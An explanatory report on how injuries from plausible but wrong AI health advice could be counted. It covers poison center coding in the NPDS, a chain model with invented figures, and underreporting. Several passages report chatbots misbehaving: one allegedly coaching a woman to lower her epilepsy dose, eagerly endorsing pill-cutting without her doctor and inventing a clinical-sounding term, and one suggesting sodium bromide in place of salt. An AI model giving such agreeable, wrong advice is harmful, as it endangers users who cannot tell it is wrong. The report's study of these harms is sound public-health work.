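# Measuring real-world harm from plausible but wrong AI health and safety advice

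## From a wrong answer to a counted injury

An AI answer engine is a chatbot or AI search summary, such as ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews, that answers a question with a single reply in its own words. A traditional search engine instead returns a list of links for the reader to choose from. Chatbots also take follow-up questions, but chatbots and search summaries are merging. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors in July that the company had combined AI Overviews with AI Mode, its conversational form of search.

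People ask AI systems what to do about a doubled dose, a burn or a spilled cleaning product. Some of the advice they get, whether to do something or not to do it, is wrong in ways that can cause injury. Counting these injuries is hard because several things have to happen between a wrong answer and a recorded injury, and cases drop out at each step.

### How many people ask

The best-known figure, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, is that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. It appears in a March editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), but is already out of date. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number above 300 million in July, about half a year after the older figure, which Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* dates to January.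 Health accounted for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages at the start of the year, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the volume as billions of messages a week.

Other companies report similar scale. *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah) reports that Microsoft receives more than 50 million health questions a day across its Bing search engine and Copilot chatbot. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) announced in May that AI Overviews has over 2.5 billion monthly users, but that figure covers all subjects, not just health.

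All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and some count people while others count messages or questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports an independent Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

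Most of these conversations could not hurt anybody. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, sorted more than 500,000 Copilot health conversations from January 2026 by purpose. Managing conditions accounted for 8% of the conversations, and 12.1% of those were about looking after minor injuries at home, or about one in a hundred of the total. Medication safety, side effects and interactions accounted for slightly less by the same arithmetic, although questions about medicines also appear under other headings. These shares matter when choosing the denominator, the number of questions, users or acts used to turn a count of injuries into a rate. Dividing injuries by 300 million people a week would make almost any harm look negligible, since most of those people were asking about lab results, insurance or meals.

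Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found that one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, often a child or an aging parent. So the person hurt by a wrong answer may never have seen it, and may be unable to tell a doctor that AI advice was involved.

### Why a wrong answer is hard to see

Margaret Lozovatsky, chief medical information officer of the American Medical Association, once asked a chatbot how to treat a urinary tract infection, and it told her to drink urine. She and her colleagues laughed, she told Santhanam (2025) in *Using an AI chatbot for therapy or health advice?*. An error like that is fairly safe because hardly anyone would believe it. She was worried about questions where the asker has no way to tell whether the answer is wrong. A chatbot generally produces the likeliest response given the text it learned from, and a likely-sounding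 sentence reads the same whether or not it is true. Laypeople can judge a stranger's advice by hesitation, bad spelling or an obvious lack of training, but fluent text has none of these signs.

*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a lawsuit over the death of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle from a seizure. Her family alleges that ChatGPT coached her on lowering the dose of her epilepsy medicine. In another exchange, apparently about an antidepressant, she asked whether she could cut her pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT enthusiastically said yes and called the practice a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment." Several medical professionals told the *New York Times* that they had never heard the term. It sounds like the terms doctors use, so a patient would have no reason to doubt it.

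Mistakes in first-aid advice are often about urgency. The *eClinicalMedicine* editorial describes an independent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in which the system often classed worsening asthma as something that could wait. A reader will see nothing wrong with calm, well-organised advice to see a doctor tomorrow. Advice about chemicals can mislead just by naming the wrong one. A 60-year-old man poisoned himself with sodium bromide after ChatGPT, according to Santhanam, suggested it as a replacement for sodium chloride (ordinary salt).

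An answer can also be wrong because the engine didn't ask for relevant details. Craig Smollin, a professor of emergency medicine who directs the San Francisco division of the California Poison Control System, makes this point in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*. How dangerous a substance is depends on the patient's age and weight, the dose, the timing and the exact product. Advice that is correct for an adult may be badly wrong for a toddler, and a parent who does not know that weight matters will not notice that the engine didn't ask about it.

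For the same reason, users' satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy. In the Pew survey, 95% of people who use chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful, but people who don't realize that a plausible answer is wrong can't rate it lower for being wrong. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 paid online participants, who rated the quality of health information about the same across types of source. Of the 63 who used chatbots for health, 12 had cross-checked what they read. This group was small and recruited online, so the exact share deserves little weight.

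### Three kinds of harmful answer

An **unsafe instruction** is AI advice that leads to injury if followed, such as a wrong dose. The editorial's example is a recommendation that infants drink water, which can be dangerous for young babies. The resulting injury is visible, and a doctor can ask about the act that caused it.

**False reassurance** is AI advice that a dangerous situation is harmless, which delays care. Chatbots in one study suggested that heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history. If the pain turns out to be a heart attack, the advice didn't cause it but did delay treatment, perhaps by a few hours, and that delay may decide whether the patient lives. The hospital will record the heart attack, but there is no diagnosis for the delay, so it goes unrecorded unless somebody asks why the patient waited.

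**Needless alarm** is AI advice that a harmless situation is dangerous. It wastes care and time and causes worry. For example, an emergency department may examine a healthy child and send the family home, with no injury to record. The waste is still real, since poison specialists often help callers manage safely at home, as the California service points out. Needless alarm also affects how an injury count should be interpreted. A company could reduce false reassurance by making its chatbot send nearly everyone to hospital, and a statistic that covered only injuries would show this as pure improvement.

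### The chain as a product

The path from question to statistic can be written as a multiplication:

**Recorded cases = Q × e × a × h × r × s**

- **Q** is the number of questions people ask.
- **e** is the share of those questions that get a dangerously wrong answer.
- **a** is the share of those answers that people act on. For false reassurance, acting on the answer means staying at home.
- **h** is the share of those acts that injure someone.
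- **r** is the share of those injuries that reach a recording system.
- **s** is the share of those recorded injuries where somebody asks about AI advice and writes the answer down.

The first four terms give the number of injuries. The last two determine how many of them anyone can see.

No single institution can observe the whole chain from wrong answer to counted injury. A company has the questions and answers in its logs but can't see what happens to the user afterward. Costa-Gomes and colleagues list this among their study's limitations: "we observe queries but not outcomes." The people who treat the injury see the patient but not the conversation.

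Poison centers are the most useful place to begin among the systems that r refers to. A poison center is a telephone service where specialists advise the public and clinicians on suspected poisonings and record each case. According to Poison Help's *AI Medical Diagnosis*, the United States has 55 of them, all free to call at any hour.

Here is the chain with numbers. **All of the values are invented** to make the arithmetic easy.

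| Term | Invented value | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 10 million questions in a year about medicines, first aid and chemicals | 10,000,000 questions |
| e | 1 in 100 | 100,000 dangerously wrong answers |
| a | 1 in 5 | 20,000 acts |
| h | 1 in 20 | 1,000 injuries |
| r | 1 in 10 | 100 injuries in the records |
| s | 1 in 50 | 2 recorded cases |

In this example, a thousand people are hurt in a year, but only two cases are recorded on average. If cases arise independently, about one year in seven will have no recorded cases at all. Spread over 55 poison centers, two cases a year means that a typical center sees one about every 27 years, too rarely for its staff to notice a pattern. If staff ask about AI advice a tenth as often, so that s is 1 in 500, the expected number falls to 0.2 a year, and about four years in five will have no recorded cases. At that rate, an empty record for the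 year is to be expected whether AI advice injures a thousand people or none.

The number of recorded cases can change even when the number of injuries doesn't. Suppose that a news story prompts clinicians to ask about chatbots ten times as often. Recorded cases would jump from two to 20 with no additional injuries. Injuries can also fall without a detectable change in recorded cases. OpenAI reported in June that the rate of ChatGPT health responses with a flagged factuality issue had fallen by 71% in two months. A flagged issue isn't the same as a dangerous answer, but if e in the invented example fell by that much, injuries would drop from 1,000 to 290, and recorded cases from an average of two a year to about 0.6. Nobody could distinguish that drop from chance, so a very large improvement in safety would go undetected.

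The formula's main practical use is to work backwards from recorded cases to injuries. Dividing the recorded cases by r × s gives the number of injuries: 2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.02) = 1,000. This calculation needs only two of the shares. If each is known to within a factor of two in either direction, the estimate lies between 250 and 4,000 at worst. Working forwards from Q means guessing four terms, and if all four are equally uncertain, the worst-case range is about 60 to 16,000. In principle, then, learning how often injuries reach a record and how often anyone asks about AI advice would help more than refining the terms at the start of the chain. But two recorded cases is a very small count. A year with two cases is compatible with a long-run average of anything from about 0.2 to 7 a year, which adds to the uncertainty in the shares.

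Filling in the terms from separate studies can mislead, because each share has to describe the cases left after the previous step. An error rate on exam-style questions is not e for the questions a frightened parent asks. Similarly, 30 of Yun and Bickmore's 63 chatbot users had followed the advice they got, but that figure covers all advice, while a covers only dangerous answers. People probably reject the absurd ones and follow the plausible ones, in which case a depends on the kind of mistake the engine makes.

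### Detecting, counting and attributing

Detecting a problem means noticing that a certain kind of harm happens at all, and one well-documented case can be enough. Counting means estimating how many such injuries occur in a given population and period. This requires some idea of r and s, plus a denominator to calculate a rate. Attribution means judging whether, and how far, AI advice caused an injury. It depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the advice, including what the person would have consulted instead.

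The chain doesn't account for what would have happened without the AI's advice. Some of the thousand injured people in the example would have found the same bad idea on a web page, or been injured without any advice. The chain also omits people who avoided hurting themselves because they got a correct answer, so even a perfect count of recorded cases would not give the net effect of AI advice on health.

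The Seattle lawsuit helps more with detection than with attribution or counting. It already gives neurologists and coroners a reason to ask about chatbots when a patient has changed a dose alone. Attribution is much harder because it depends on whether the woman would have died when she did on the dose her doctor prescribed. By the lawsuit's own account, as Dupré reports it, her medicines had been losing their effect since about 2021 and she was having seizures almost daily. The case offers almost nothing for counting, because nobody knows how many similar deaths there were in which no family read the chat history. Even a researcher who showed that injuries are more common among people who follow AI advice than among similar people who do not might be unable to name a single patient whom the advice harmed.

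## How poison centers record and code a case

US poison centers record each call as a row of codes in a national database within minutes. The codes describe in detail the substance, how it entered the body and its effect on the patient. They include very little about why the person thought the act was safe, which is the information needed to count injuries from AI advice.

America's Poison Centers (2026), the association that represents the centers and owns the National Poison Data System (NPDS), counted 2,418,426 cases in 2024. Of these, 2,092,689 were human exposures, meaning actual or suspected contact with a substance, and 285,736 were requests for information. The rest, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*, were 34,919 animal exposures and 5,082 suspected exposures that turned out not to have happened. The totals leave out people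 who used webPOISONCONTROL, an online tool for assessing a possible poisoning without a phone call. The association counts 53 centers for 2024, while the National Capital Poison Center counts 55.

### From the call to the national record

In a hypothetical call, a father says his two-year-old daughter has got into her grandmother's allergy tablets. A specialist in poison information, often a nurse or pharmacist, asks for the child's age and weight, the exact product, the time, any symptoms and the largest number of tablets that could be missing. The specialist assesses the risk as if she swallowed that many. If that amount would be harmless, the father can watch her at home. If it might be harmful, the specialist either sends them to a hospital or calls back in a few hours to check on her. If the father finds the missing tablets under the couch, the case becomes a confirmed nonexposure.

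The specialist documents the call in a narrative note, which stays at the center, and in coded fields, which go to the NPDS. The rules for the fields are in the *NPDS Coding Users' Manual* (2014), published by the American Association of Poison Control Centers, which has since changed its name.

Under those rules, the specialist has to decide early on whether the call is about an exposure or only a request for information, which involves no patient. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman she can combine two medicines, but she has doubts and calls the center before taking them. That is an information call about a drug interaction. If she has already taken them, and either the two are known to interact or she has symptoms, it is an exposure. Information calls normally have no reason code and no medical outcome, so when a center catches a wrong AI answer before the caller acts on it, the case is counted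 among the 285,736 information calls with little detail. Those near misses would be some of the most useful evidence about which wrong answers people are inclined to follow.

The center's software uploads the coded fields automatically. The *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System (NPDS)* (2023) gives a median upload interval of 4.72 minutes, with the middle half of intervals between 4.40 and 9.27 minutes. Automatic checks then look for contradictions. The NPDS rejects a record in which a patient received a breathing tube but never went to a health care facility. An improbable but possible entry, such as a suspected suicide in a six-year-old, triggers a warning that staff can override after confirming the entry. These checks find entries that conflict with each other, but they miss a false entry that is consistent with the rest of the record.

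Software also compares incoming counts with past counts and flags unusual rises, and staff read the flagged cases to see whether anything connects them. Suppose a center usually gets four mushroom calls a week in autumn, then gets 15 in one week. If calls arrive independently, chance alone would produce a week like that about once in 50,000 weeks, so the rise is worth investigating. Now suppose AI advice injures 15 people across the country in one week, each with a different product, such as a blood-pressure tablet or a drain cleaner. No product's count rises by more than one, so nothing stands out. Anomaly detection could pick up injuries from one wrong answer that an AI answer engine gave to many people about the same product, but it would probably miss the same number of injuries from many different wrong answers.

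Case data are published long after centers upload them. Centers can revise a case as new information comes in, and America's Poison Centers locks each year's data in the fall of the following year, according to its *Non-Member Data Request Form*. The annual report usually follows in December, according to the association's *Annual Reports* page. Outside researchers can buy data earlier, and delivery generally takes six to eight weeks after they sign a contract, or two weeks for an extra fee, according to the association's *NPDS Frequently Asked Questions*. Summaries of individual deaths take longest, and those for 2025 will not be available until January 2027, according to the association's *NPDS Member Data Request Form 2026* (2026).

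### Substances and reasons

The NPDS codes substances more precisely than any other part of a case. Specialists try to identify the product down to the brand, using Poisindex, a commercial database that lists more than 483,000 products, according to America's Poison Centers. Each product falls under one of about 1,000 generic codes, such as a type of bleach or a class of sedative. If a caller knows only that the bottle held bleach, the specialist can still assign a generic code. One case can list several substances, ranked by how much each contributed to the patient's condition. The specialist also codes the route, such as swallowing, breathing in, or contact with the skin or eyes, and whether the recorded amount is exact, an estimate or the maximum possible.

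The reason code records the circumstances of the exposure. The coding manual lists 19 reasons in five groups. The shares below are the National Capital Poison Center's figures for human exposures in 2024.

| Group | Reason codes | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | General; environmental; occupational; therapeutic error; misuse; bite or sting; food poisoning; unknown | 77.8% |
| Intentional | Suspected suicide; misuse; abuse; unknown | 17.7% |
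| Adverse reaction | Drug; food; other | 2.5% |
| Other | Contamination or tampering; malicious; withdrawal | 0.9% |
| Unknown | Unknown reason | 1.0% |

"General" covers most accidents involving small children. A therapeutic error is an unintended departure from the proper use of a medicine, such as when both parents give a child the same dose because neither knows the other already has. Misuse means using something incorrectly, while abuse means using it to get high.

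These categories fit AI advice badly. A person who follows a wrong answer in good faith has acted on purpose without meaning to do anything improper. The manual's examples of intentional misuse include someone who deliberately raises the dose of a medicine to get more benefit. So if a chatbot tells a woman that she can safely take more of her painkiller, and she does, one specialist could record intentional misuse and another a therapeutic error. The first code counts as intentional and the second as unintentional, which is usually the first breakdown published. The man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide is hard to code for the same reason, since he took the bromide on purpose but did not mean to poison himself.

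Other countries categorize cases differently. Ireland's National Poisons Information Centre (2025) sorted its 2024 enquiries by circumstance and counted 6,516 accidental poisonings, 2,351 therapeutic errors, 1,236 intentional overdoses and 250 cases of recreational abuse. Ireland counts therapeutic errors separately from accidents, while the US counts them as one kind of unintentional exposure, so the Irish figure for accidents and the US figure for unintentional exposures measure different things. Neither set of categories includes advice, so comparing injuries from AI advice between countries would first require agreement on a new item.

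For a therapeutic error, the US specialist must also choose from 16 scenarios for what went wrong. Several are about the dose: a tenfold error, confused units, a misread dispensing cup, a medicine taken twice, doses too close together, or two products with the same ingredient. Others cover the wrong medicine, someone else's medicine, the wrong strength, the wrong route, a drug interaction, exposure through breast milk, and mistakes by health professionals. Two are catch-alls, which specialists sometimes use even when a more specific scenario would fit.

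A second group of scenarios covers fumes, including one for mixed products that give off a toxic vapor. The manual's table lists the fume scenarios as required for specialists to use, but its later explanation makes every scenario optional except those for therapeutic errors. A count of mixed-product cases from that field could therefore reflect the coding habits of individual centers as well as the number of accidents.

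### Effects, care and outcome

For every symptom or abnormal test result, the specialist records whether it was related to the exposure, unrelated, or of unknown relation. This is a judgment about whether the substance caused the symptom or result. The record has no equivalent entry for whether a piece of advice led to the exposure.

The management site shows where the patient got care. The main options are that the patient stayed outside any health care facility, was already in one or on the way when the center heard about the case, or went to one on the center's advice. According to the National Capital Poison Center, 66.6% of exposures in 2024 needed no care beyond observation where they happened.

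This field could help identify some needless alarm. If a chatbot sends a healthy child to an emergency department and the hospital calls the center, the record will show a harmless exposure in a patient already in care. A researcher could track whether such cases are becoming more common, but the count would also include families who went to hospital out of ordinary worry or because a relative told them to go.

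Medical outcome is the field used to measure injury, rather than just contact with a substance. The coding manual has 11 codes for it.

| Medical outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No effect | The patient developed no symptoms from the exposure |
| Minor effect | Symptoms bothered the patient very little and left no lasting disability |
| Moderate effect | Symptoms were more pronounced, longer or more widespread in the body, but did not threaten life or leave lasting disability |
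| Major effect | Symptoms threatened life or left significant disability or disfigurement |
| Death | The patient died from the exposure or a direct complication of it |
| Not followed, judged nontoxic | The specialist expected no effects and did not check |
| Not followed, minimal effects possible | The specialist expected a minor effect at worst and did not check |
| Unable to follow, judged potentially toxic | The center lost contact, and a moderate, major or fatal outcome was possible |
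| Unrelated effect | The exposure probably did not cause the symptoms |
| Confirmed nonexposure | Reliable evidence showed that the exposure never happened |
| Death, indirect report | The center learned of the death from a source such as a medical examiner or a newspaper, without a request for help |

The first four codes require follow-up, unless the call comes so late that the outcome is already clear. The three codes for cases without a known outcome are predictions. The 2024 figure that 83% of exposures were nontoxic, minimally toxic or had at most a minor effect therefore combines observed outcomes with specialists' predictions. These predictions are usually easy to make, as with a toddler who has licked a bar of soap, but they depend on what the caller said about the product and the amount. A caller who has just had a wrong answer from a chatbot may repeat the mistake to the specialist.

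Poison centers have a code for seriously poisoned patients they lose touch with. Some of those patients recover and some may die, but the record does not show which. A study that counted only confirmed major effects and deaths would treat all of them as uninjured.

The NPDS has a coded field for the date and time of the first call to the center, but centers record the time of the exposure only in the narrative note. This is a serious gap for measuring harm from false reassurance. If a chatbot tells someone to wait and see, and the person calls six hours later in a worse state, the national record includes the person's condition but not the six-hour delay.

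### How far to trust the codes

A coded record can be wrong because the specialist chose the wrong code or because the specialist correctly coded false information. Prosser, Smith and colleagues measured a version of the second problem in *Inaccuracy of ECG interpretations reported to the poison center*. An ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, helps show how badly some poisons have affected a patient. The researchers took 200 cases in which the center had both the caller's reading of the ECG and a faxed copy of the tracing. A heart-rhythm specialist who did not know the caller's reading interpreted each tracing. The two readings agreed completely in 78 cases, or 39%.

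That may be less serious than it sounds. Complete agreement is a strict test, and some disagreements don't affect treatment, so the researchers also had a panel of toxicologists judge whether each one mattered. Callers may also have been more likely to fax a tracing that puzzled them. Still, reading an ECG takes training, so the callers probably had medical training, and they were describing a document in front of them. A layperson's memory of what a chatbot said several hours earlier is likely to be less reliable.

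Under the manual, a negative hospital test is not enough to reclassify a case as a nonexposure, because the patient may have swallowed too little for the test to detect. The exposure count therefore includes some people who tested negative. America's Poison Centers requires anyone who publishes NPDS data to state that the records come from callers' own reports and that the association cannot completely verify each one.

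The 2022 annual report (Gummin, Mowry and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team of toxicologists evaluates fatal cases, including grading how far the exposure was responsible for the death. For the other two million or so cases a year, the code chosen at the center is generally final.

### Teenagers and diphenhydramine

Despite these weaknesses, the coding works well when the problem is a substance. In June 2026, America's Poison Centers warned that teenagers' cases involving diphenhydramine, the active ingredient in the allergy medicine Benadryl and some sleep aids, had risen 31.9%, from 10,068 in 2024 to 13,284 in 2025 (*News & Alerts*, 2026). Exposures to all substances in the same age group rose by only 5.1%. If diphenhydramine cases had risen at the same rate, there would have been about 10,600 in 2025, so the overall increase does not explain roughly 2,700 of the actual cases.

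The association needed only a substance code, an age and a date to find the rise in teenage diphenhydramine cases, and it did so quickly. On June 11, the day before the warning appeared, Good Morning America's *Amid social media challenge, calls to poison centers for Benadryl among teens* (2026) reported the association's figures for January to May. By the end of June there had been 7,292 teenage cases involving diphenhydramine alone, nearly double the number in the first half of 2025.

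The association's explanation is less secure. It says the rise "appears to be driven by teens using diphenhydramine on purpose to get high", and its evidence is that 13.7% of diphenhydramine-only cases in 2026 were coded as intentional abuse, up from 7.3% in 2020. But 13.7% of 7,292 cases is about 1,000, while the increase over the first half of 2025 was around 3,500. Even if there had been no abuse cases a year earlier, cases coded as abuse would explain less than a third of the rise. The association could still be right if many teenagers who wanted to get high were given another reason code, such as "intentional, unknown". Suspected suicide is another possible explanation, and it would call for a very different response.

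The codes include even less information about where the teenagers got the idea. Social media users had posted videos of themselves taking too much diphenhydramine. In Connecticut, three children died from apparent overdoses of the drug within about two months, and state officials told reporters that they could not confirm a link to a social media challenge. The closest NPDS code is an optional scenario for a dare or similar behavior, with no place to record a platform or video. Researchers looking for cases involving AI advice face the same problem, because the national data can show that more people are taking a substance, perhaps deliberately, but not who or what suggested it.

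### The missing field for advice

The coding manual describes the NPDS fields under 50 headings, and none is for the source of the advice that a person followed. The closest option is a scenario called health professional error, which the specialist records if a patient takes the wrong medicine or dose because of a mistake by a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other health professional. The rules normally allow only one scenario per case, but they make an exception for this one, so the record can show, for example, both that the patient took a tenfold dose and that a professional was to blame. If a chatbot gives the same wrong instruction, the record shows only the tenfold dose.

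It is uncertain whether America's Poison Centers has since added a code for AI. The manual dates from 2014 and has later editions, but the association treats it as proprietary, so outsiders cannot simply look up the latest codes. The 2024 annual report doesn't help, because it covers cases from before 2025. The news items that the association posted between late October 2025 and early July 2026 mention no such code, but this is weak evidence because the association could change its codes without announcing it.

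The last term in the chain from question to statistic, s, is zero for the coded national data if there is still no code for AI advice, even when every specialist asks every caller about it. Nobody could then estimate the number of injuries from the national count, because that would mean dividing by zero. A local center could still have a reasonably high s if its specialists ask often and write careful notes.

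### Three invented calls

Here is how three cases would probably look under the 2014 rules. **All three are invented.**

In the first, a 60-year-old man mistakenly takes his evening blood-pressure tablet a second time. He asks a chatbot about it, is told there is nothing to worry about, and goes to bed. Five hours later he nearly faints on the way to the bathroom, and his wife calls the poison center. The specialist sends him to hospital, where his blood pressure soon recovers with treatment.

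In the second, a woman asks an AI answer engine how to remove a bathroom stain, and it recommends mixing two cleaning products. The fumes make her cough, so she goes outside and calls the center. When the specialist calls back an hour later, she feels fine.

In the third, a man photographs a wild mushroom and a chatbot identifies it as an edible species. He eats it for dinner. By the next morning he is vomiting, and his daughter calls the poison center. The specialist refers him to a hospital, but he leaves against medical advice and the center cannot reach him again.

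| Field | Double dose | Mixed cleaning products | Misidentified mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | The exact tablet | Both products | A generic mushroom code |
| Route | Swallowed | Breathed in | Swallowed |
| Reason | Therapeutic error | Intentional misuse | Probably unintentional, general |
| Scenario | Took medicine twice by mistake | Products mixed, toxic fumes | Optional, perhaps none |
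| Management site | Referred to a health care facility | Managed on site | Referred to a health care facility |
| Medical outcome | Moderate effect | Minor effect | Unable to follow, potentially toxic |
| Absent from the codes | The false reassurance and the five-hour delay | The recommendation to mix | The wrong identification and the time since dinner |

The double dose is the easiest case to code and the most misleading. Everything in the record is correct, but a reader would conclude that a forgetful man took a tablet twice. The chatbot led to the five hours he spent in bed, not to the double dose. Those hours may or may not have made him worse, and they appear only in the note.

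The reason code for the cleaning products depends on how the woman describes what happened. The manual codes mixing products to make a stronger cleaner as intentional misuse, and mixing them by mistake after misreading a label as unintentional misuse. She meant to mix them but didn't know it was dangerous. If her son breathed in the fumes in the next room, he would get his own record, with an environmental reason code and a case number linking it to hers, so the injuries from one wrong answer would be recorded under two different reasons.

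The manual's reason codes include no example that matches the mushroom case. Plant poisonings are usually coded as unintentional and general, and most specialists would probably code a mushroom the same way, though food poisoning or unintentional misuse would be defensible. The outcome is unknown. If he later died at home, his death might never appear in the national record.

A researcher searching the NPDS for AI injuries would find nothing that links these three patients. Their records list different substances, reasons and outcomes. Two are among the year's roughly 1.6 million unintentional exposures, and the third is among the intentional ones. An "AI involved" box would connect them, but it would also group a man who received advice from a chatbot to wait with a woman who received instructions from an AI answer engine to mix chemicals. A useful code would have to separate false reassurance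 from unsafe instructions.

### Adding a code and searching the notes

New substances are easy to add. America's Poison Centers says that Poisindex can include a new product for immediate use in an outbreak or chemical emergency. Precise substance codes also let centers track a new drug separately from related drugs. The association counted 901 exposures to 7-hydroxymitragynine, a concentrated derivative of the plant kratom, in the first half of 2026, compared with 593 in all of 2025. Centers can't track AI advice this way, because a chatbot is not a substance and listing it as one would distort the count of products in each case.

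A new scenario would suit the purpose better. The association has changed the list before, retiring two scenarios in January 2011, one of them for caregivers who failed to supervise a child. But a national change takes some work. The association's board approved the 2014 manual, and at that time centers used four commercial software packages, whose vendors had to pay for any changes the association required. A copy of the code for health professional errors would leave out the cleaning products and the mushroom, because that code belongs to the dosing scenarios, which apply only to therapeutic errors and adverse reactions.

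Centers could start much sooner by using what the coding manual calls free areas, seven blank fields in each record that a center can use however it likes, as long as the entry is a whole number. One center could decide that a 1 in the first field means the caller had consulted an AI answer engine, but a 1 in the same field might mean something different at another center. If all the centers agreed on a field and a set of numbers, they would have a temporary national category without waiting for new software. They would also have to agree on a new intake question and on a separate number for "asked, and the answer was no". Otherwise a blank could mean either that the caller had used no AI or that nobody had asked.

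Recording the name of the AI product could also make the data harder to get. The association releases data with brand names only to the company that owns the brand, or to others with that company's written permission. That rule is for medicines and household goods, but if the association also applied it to chatbots, researchers would need OpenAI's permission to get the cases that name ChatGPT.

For past cases, researchers can look for mentions of AI advice only in the narrative notes. The individual centers hold these notes, so a national search would need the cooperation of more than 50 organizations, each with its own guidelines for writing them. The association can ask for copies with the patient's identity removed, for quality checks or public health purposes. A researcher could then search for "ChatGPT", "Gemini", "chatbot" and likely misspellings, and read every match to see whether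 the AI advice came before or after the injury.

Such a search would find real cases and miss many others. The manual allows brief notes, and one of its sample explanations of a reason is just "Both parents dosed child with medicine." A busy specialist who needs to know what a child swallowed has little reason to add that the mother had asked a chatbot first. Even a more informative note can be ambiguous. If the specialist writes that the mother "googled it", the mother may have read a hospital's website or the AI Overview above it, and by the time a researcher finds the note, she may not remember which.

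## How many cases the records miss

Searching poison center notes for mentions of chatbots finds only people whose cases reached a poison center. Most fatal poisonings in the United States never do, and neither do many that end in an emergency department. Epidemiologists call the gap between actual and recorded cases underreporting. It determines r, the share of injuries that reach a recording system, in the chain from question to statistic. America's Poison Centers requires anyone who publishes its data to warn that the data "do not reflect the entire universe" of US exposures.

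### People who never call

Many people treat themselves and leave no record anywhere, such as someone who splashes cleaner on his hand, rinses it and feels better. Others go straight to hospital, and the poison center has a record only if a clinician decides to phone. *Rapid Turnaround Time for Toxic Alcohol Testing*, a study based on poison center records, warns that clinicians may leave out cases that look harmless or easy to treat. Cases can also go unrecorded because some people die before anyone can call.

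*Poison-related visits in a pediatric emergency department* (Johnson, Tak and colleagues, 2019) lists reasons that minority and poorer families in earlier studies gave for not calling the service. These include not knowing that it exists, fearing that they will seem negligent, and doubting that they can explain the problem in English.

People who have taken illegal drugs may be afraid to tell a stranger. Drummond, in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, writes that some people ask AI instead of calling a poison center because AI seems anonymous, although poison centers keep calls confidential and many chatbot companies store conversations. Drummond gives no figures, but if the pattern is real, the people who rely most on chatbots for drug advice are also among the least likely to appear in poison center records, and r is lower for injuries from AI advice than for other poisonings.

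Some people never realize they have been poisoned. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide thought he was improving his diet, so he had no reason to call anyone.

A mother who would once have called a poison center may now ask ChatGPT instead. As more people do this, centers hear about a smaller share of poisonings, so their counts could fall even as injuries rise.

### Comparing poison centers with other records

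The simplest way to measure underreporting is to compare the poison centers' total with a larger one. The National Capital Poison Center's *Infographic supporting information* collects four such comparisons. In one, *Poisoning mortality in the United States* (Hoppe-Roberts, Lloyd and Chyka, 2000) compares poison center deaths with death certificates for 1994.

A stricter method is to look for the same individuals in both sets of records. *Medical examiner and medical toxicologist agreement on cause of death* (Vlahov, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) did this for seven years of poisoning deaths in New York City. Bloom, Sharpe and colleagues (2024) searched the records of New York State's two poison centers for 36 suicides by one poison, all confirmed by medical examiners.

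| Cases | Number in the larger source | Share in poison center records | Individuals matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US exposures, 2003 | Over 4 million (an estimate) | Under 60% | No |
| US emergency visits for drug poisoning, 2008–2011 | 1.2 million a year | 40.5% | No |
| US poisoning deaths, 1994 | 16,527 | 4.6% | No |
| US poisoning deaths, 2014 | 51,966 | 3.0% | No |
| New York City poisoning deaths over seven years | 7,050 | 4.6% | Yes |
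| Suicides by one poison, New York, 2019–2022 | 36 | 2.8% | Yes |

The New York City figure, which comes from the 321 deaths that Vlahov and colleagues matched, is uncertain because Bloom and colleagues cite the same study for a capture rate of 2.4%. Either way, poison centers hear about very few deaths, which is consistent with the latest totals. Good Health Blog's *What America's Poison Centers Learned in 2024* reports that poison centers recorded 2,809 deaths that year. That is 3.7% of the 75,791 US poisoning deaths that the National Safety Council counts for 2024.

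Poison center data miss these cases mainly because no one needs treatment advice for a person who is already dead. In the study by Bloom and colleagues, 31 of the 36 people were dead when found. Of the five who reached a hospital, one appears in the data under the right substance, one appears as an overdose of a different drug, and three don't appear at all.

The deaths that centers do hear about are also unrepresentative. According to the 1994 counts in Hoppe-Roberts and colleagues, the centers recorded 2% of accidental deaths from drugs, but about 8% of accidental deaths from other substances and of intentional poisonings. Overall, about 22 people died for every death the centers recorded. A researcher who multiplied every category by 22 would have estimated fewer than half the true number of accidental drug deaths and nearly twice the true number of accidental deaths from other substances.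 If AI advice kills some people through medicines and others through household chemicals, the chemicals could easily look like the bigger problem in the records when they aren't.

Hospital records also miss cases. Johnson and colleagues used billing codes to find poisoned children at a hospital in Utah, and later found that the codes had missed 131 cases listed in the poison center's files. They located hospital records for 118 of these patients, 76 of whom had no poisoning code for the visit. In *Surveillance of Poisoning and Drug Overdose Through Hospital Discharge Coding*, Blanc and Jones compared four ways of counting poisonings at two city hospitals and found that a patient's chance of being counted depended partly on age, suicidal intent and whether the hospital admitted the patient.

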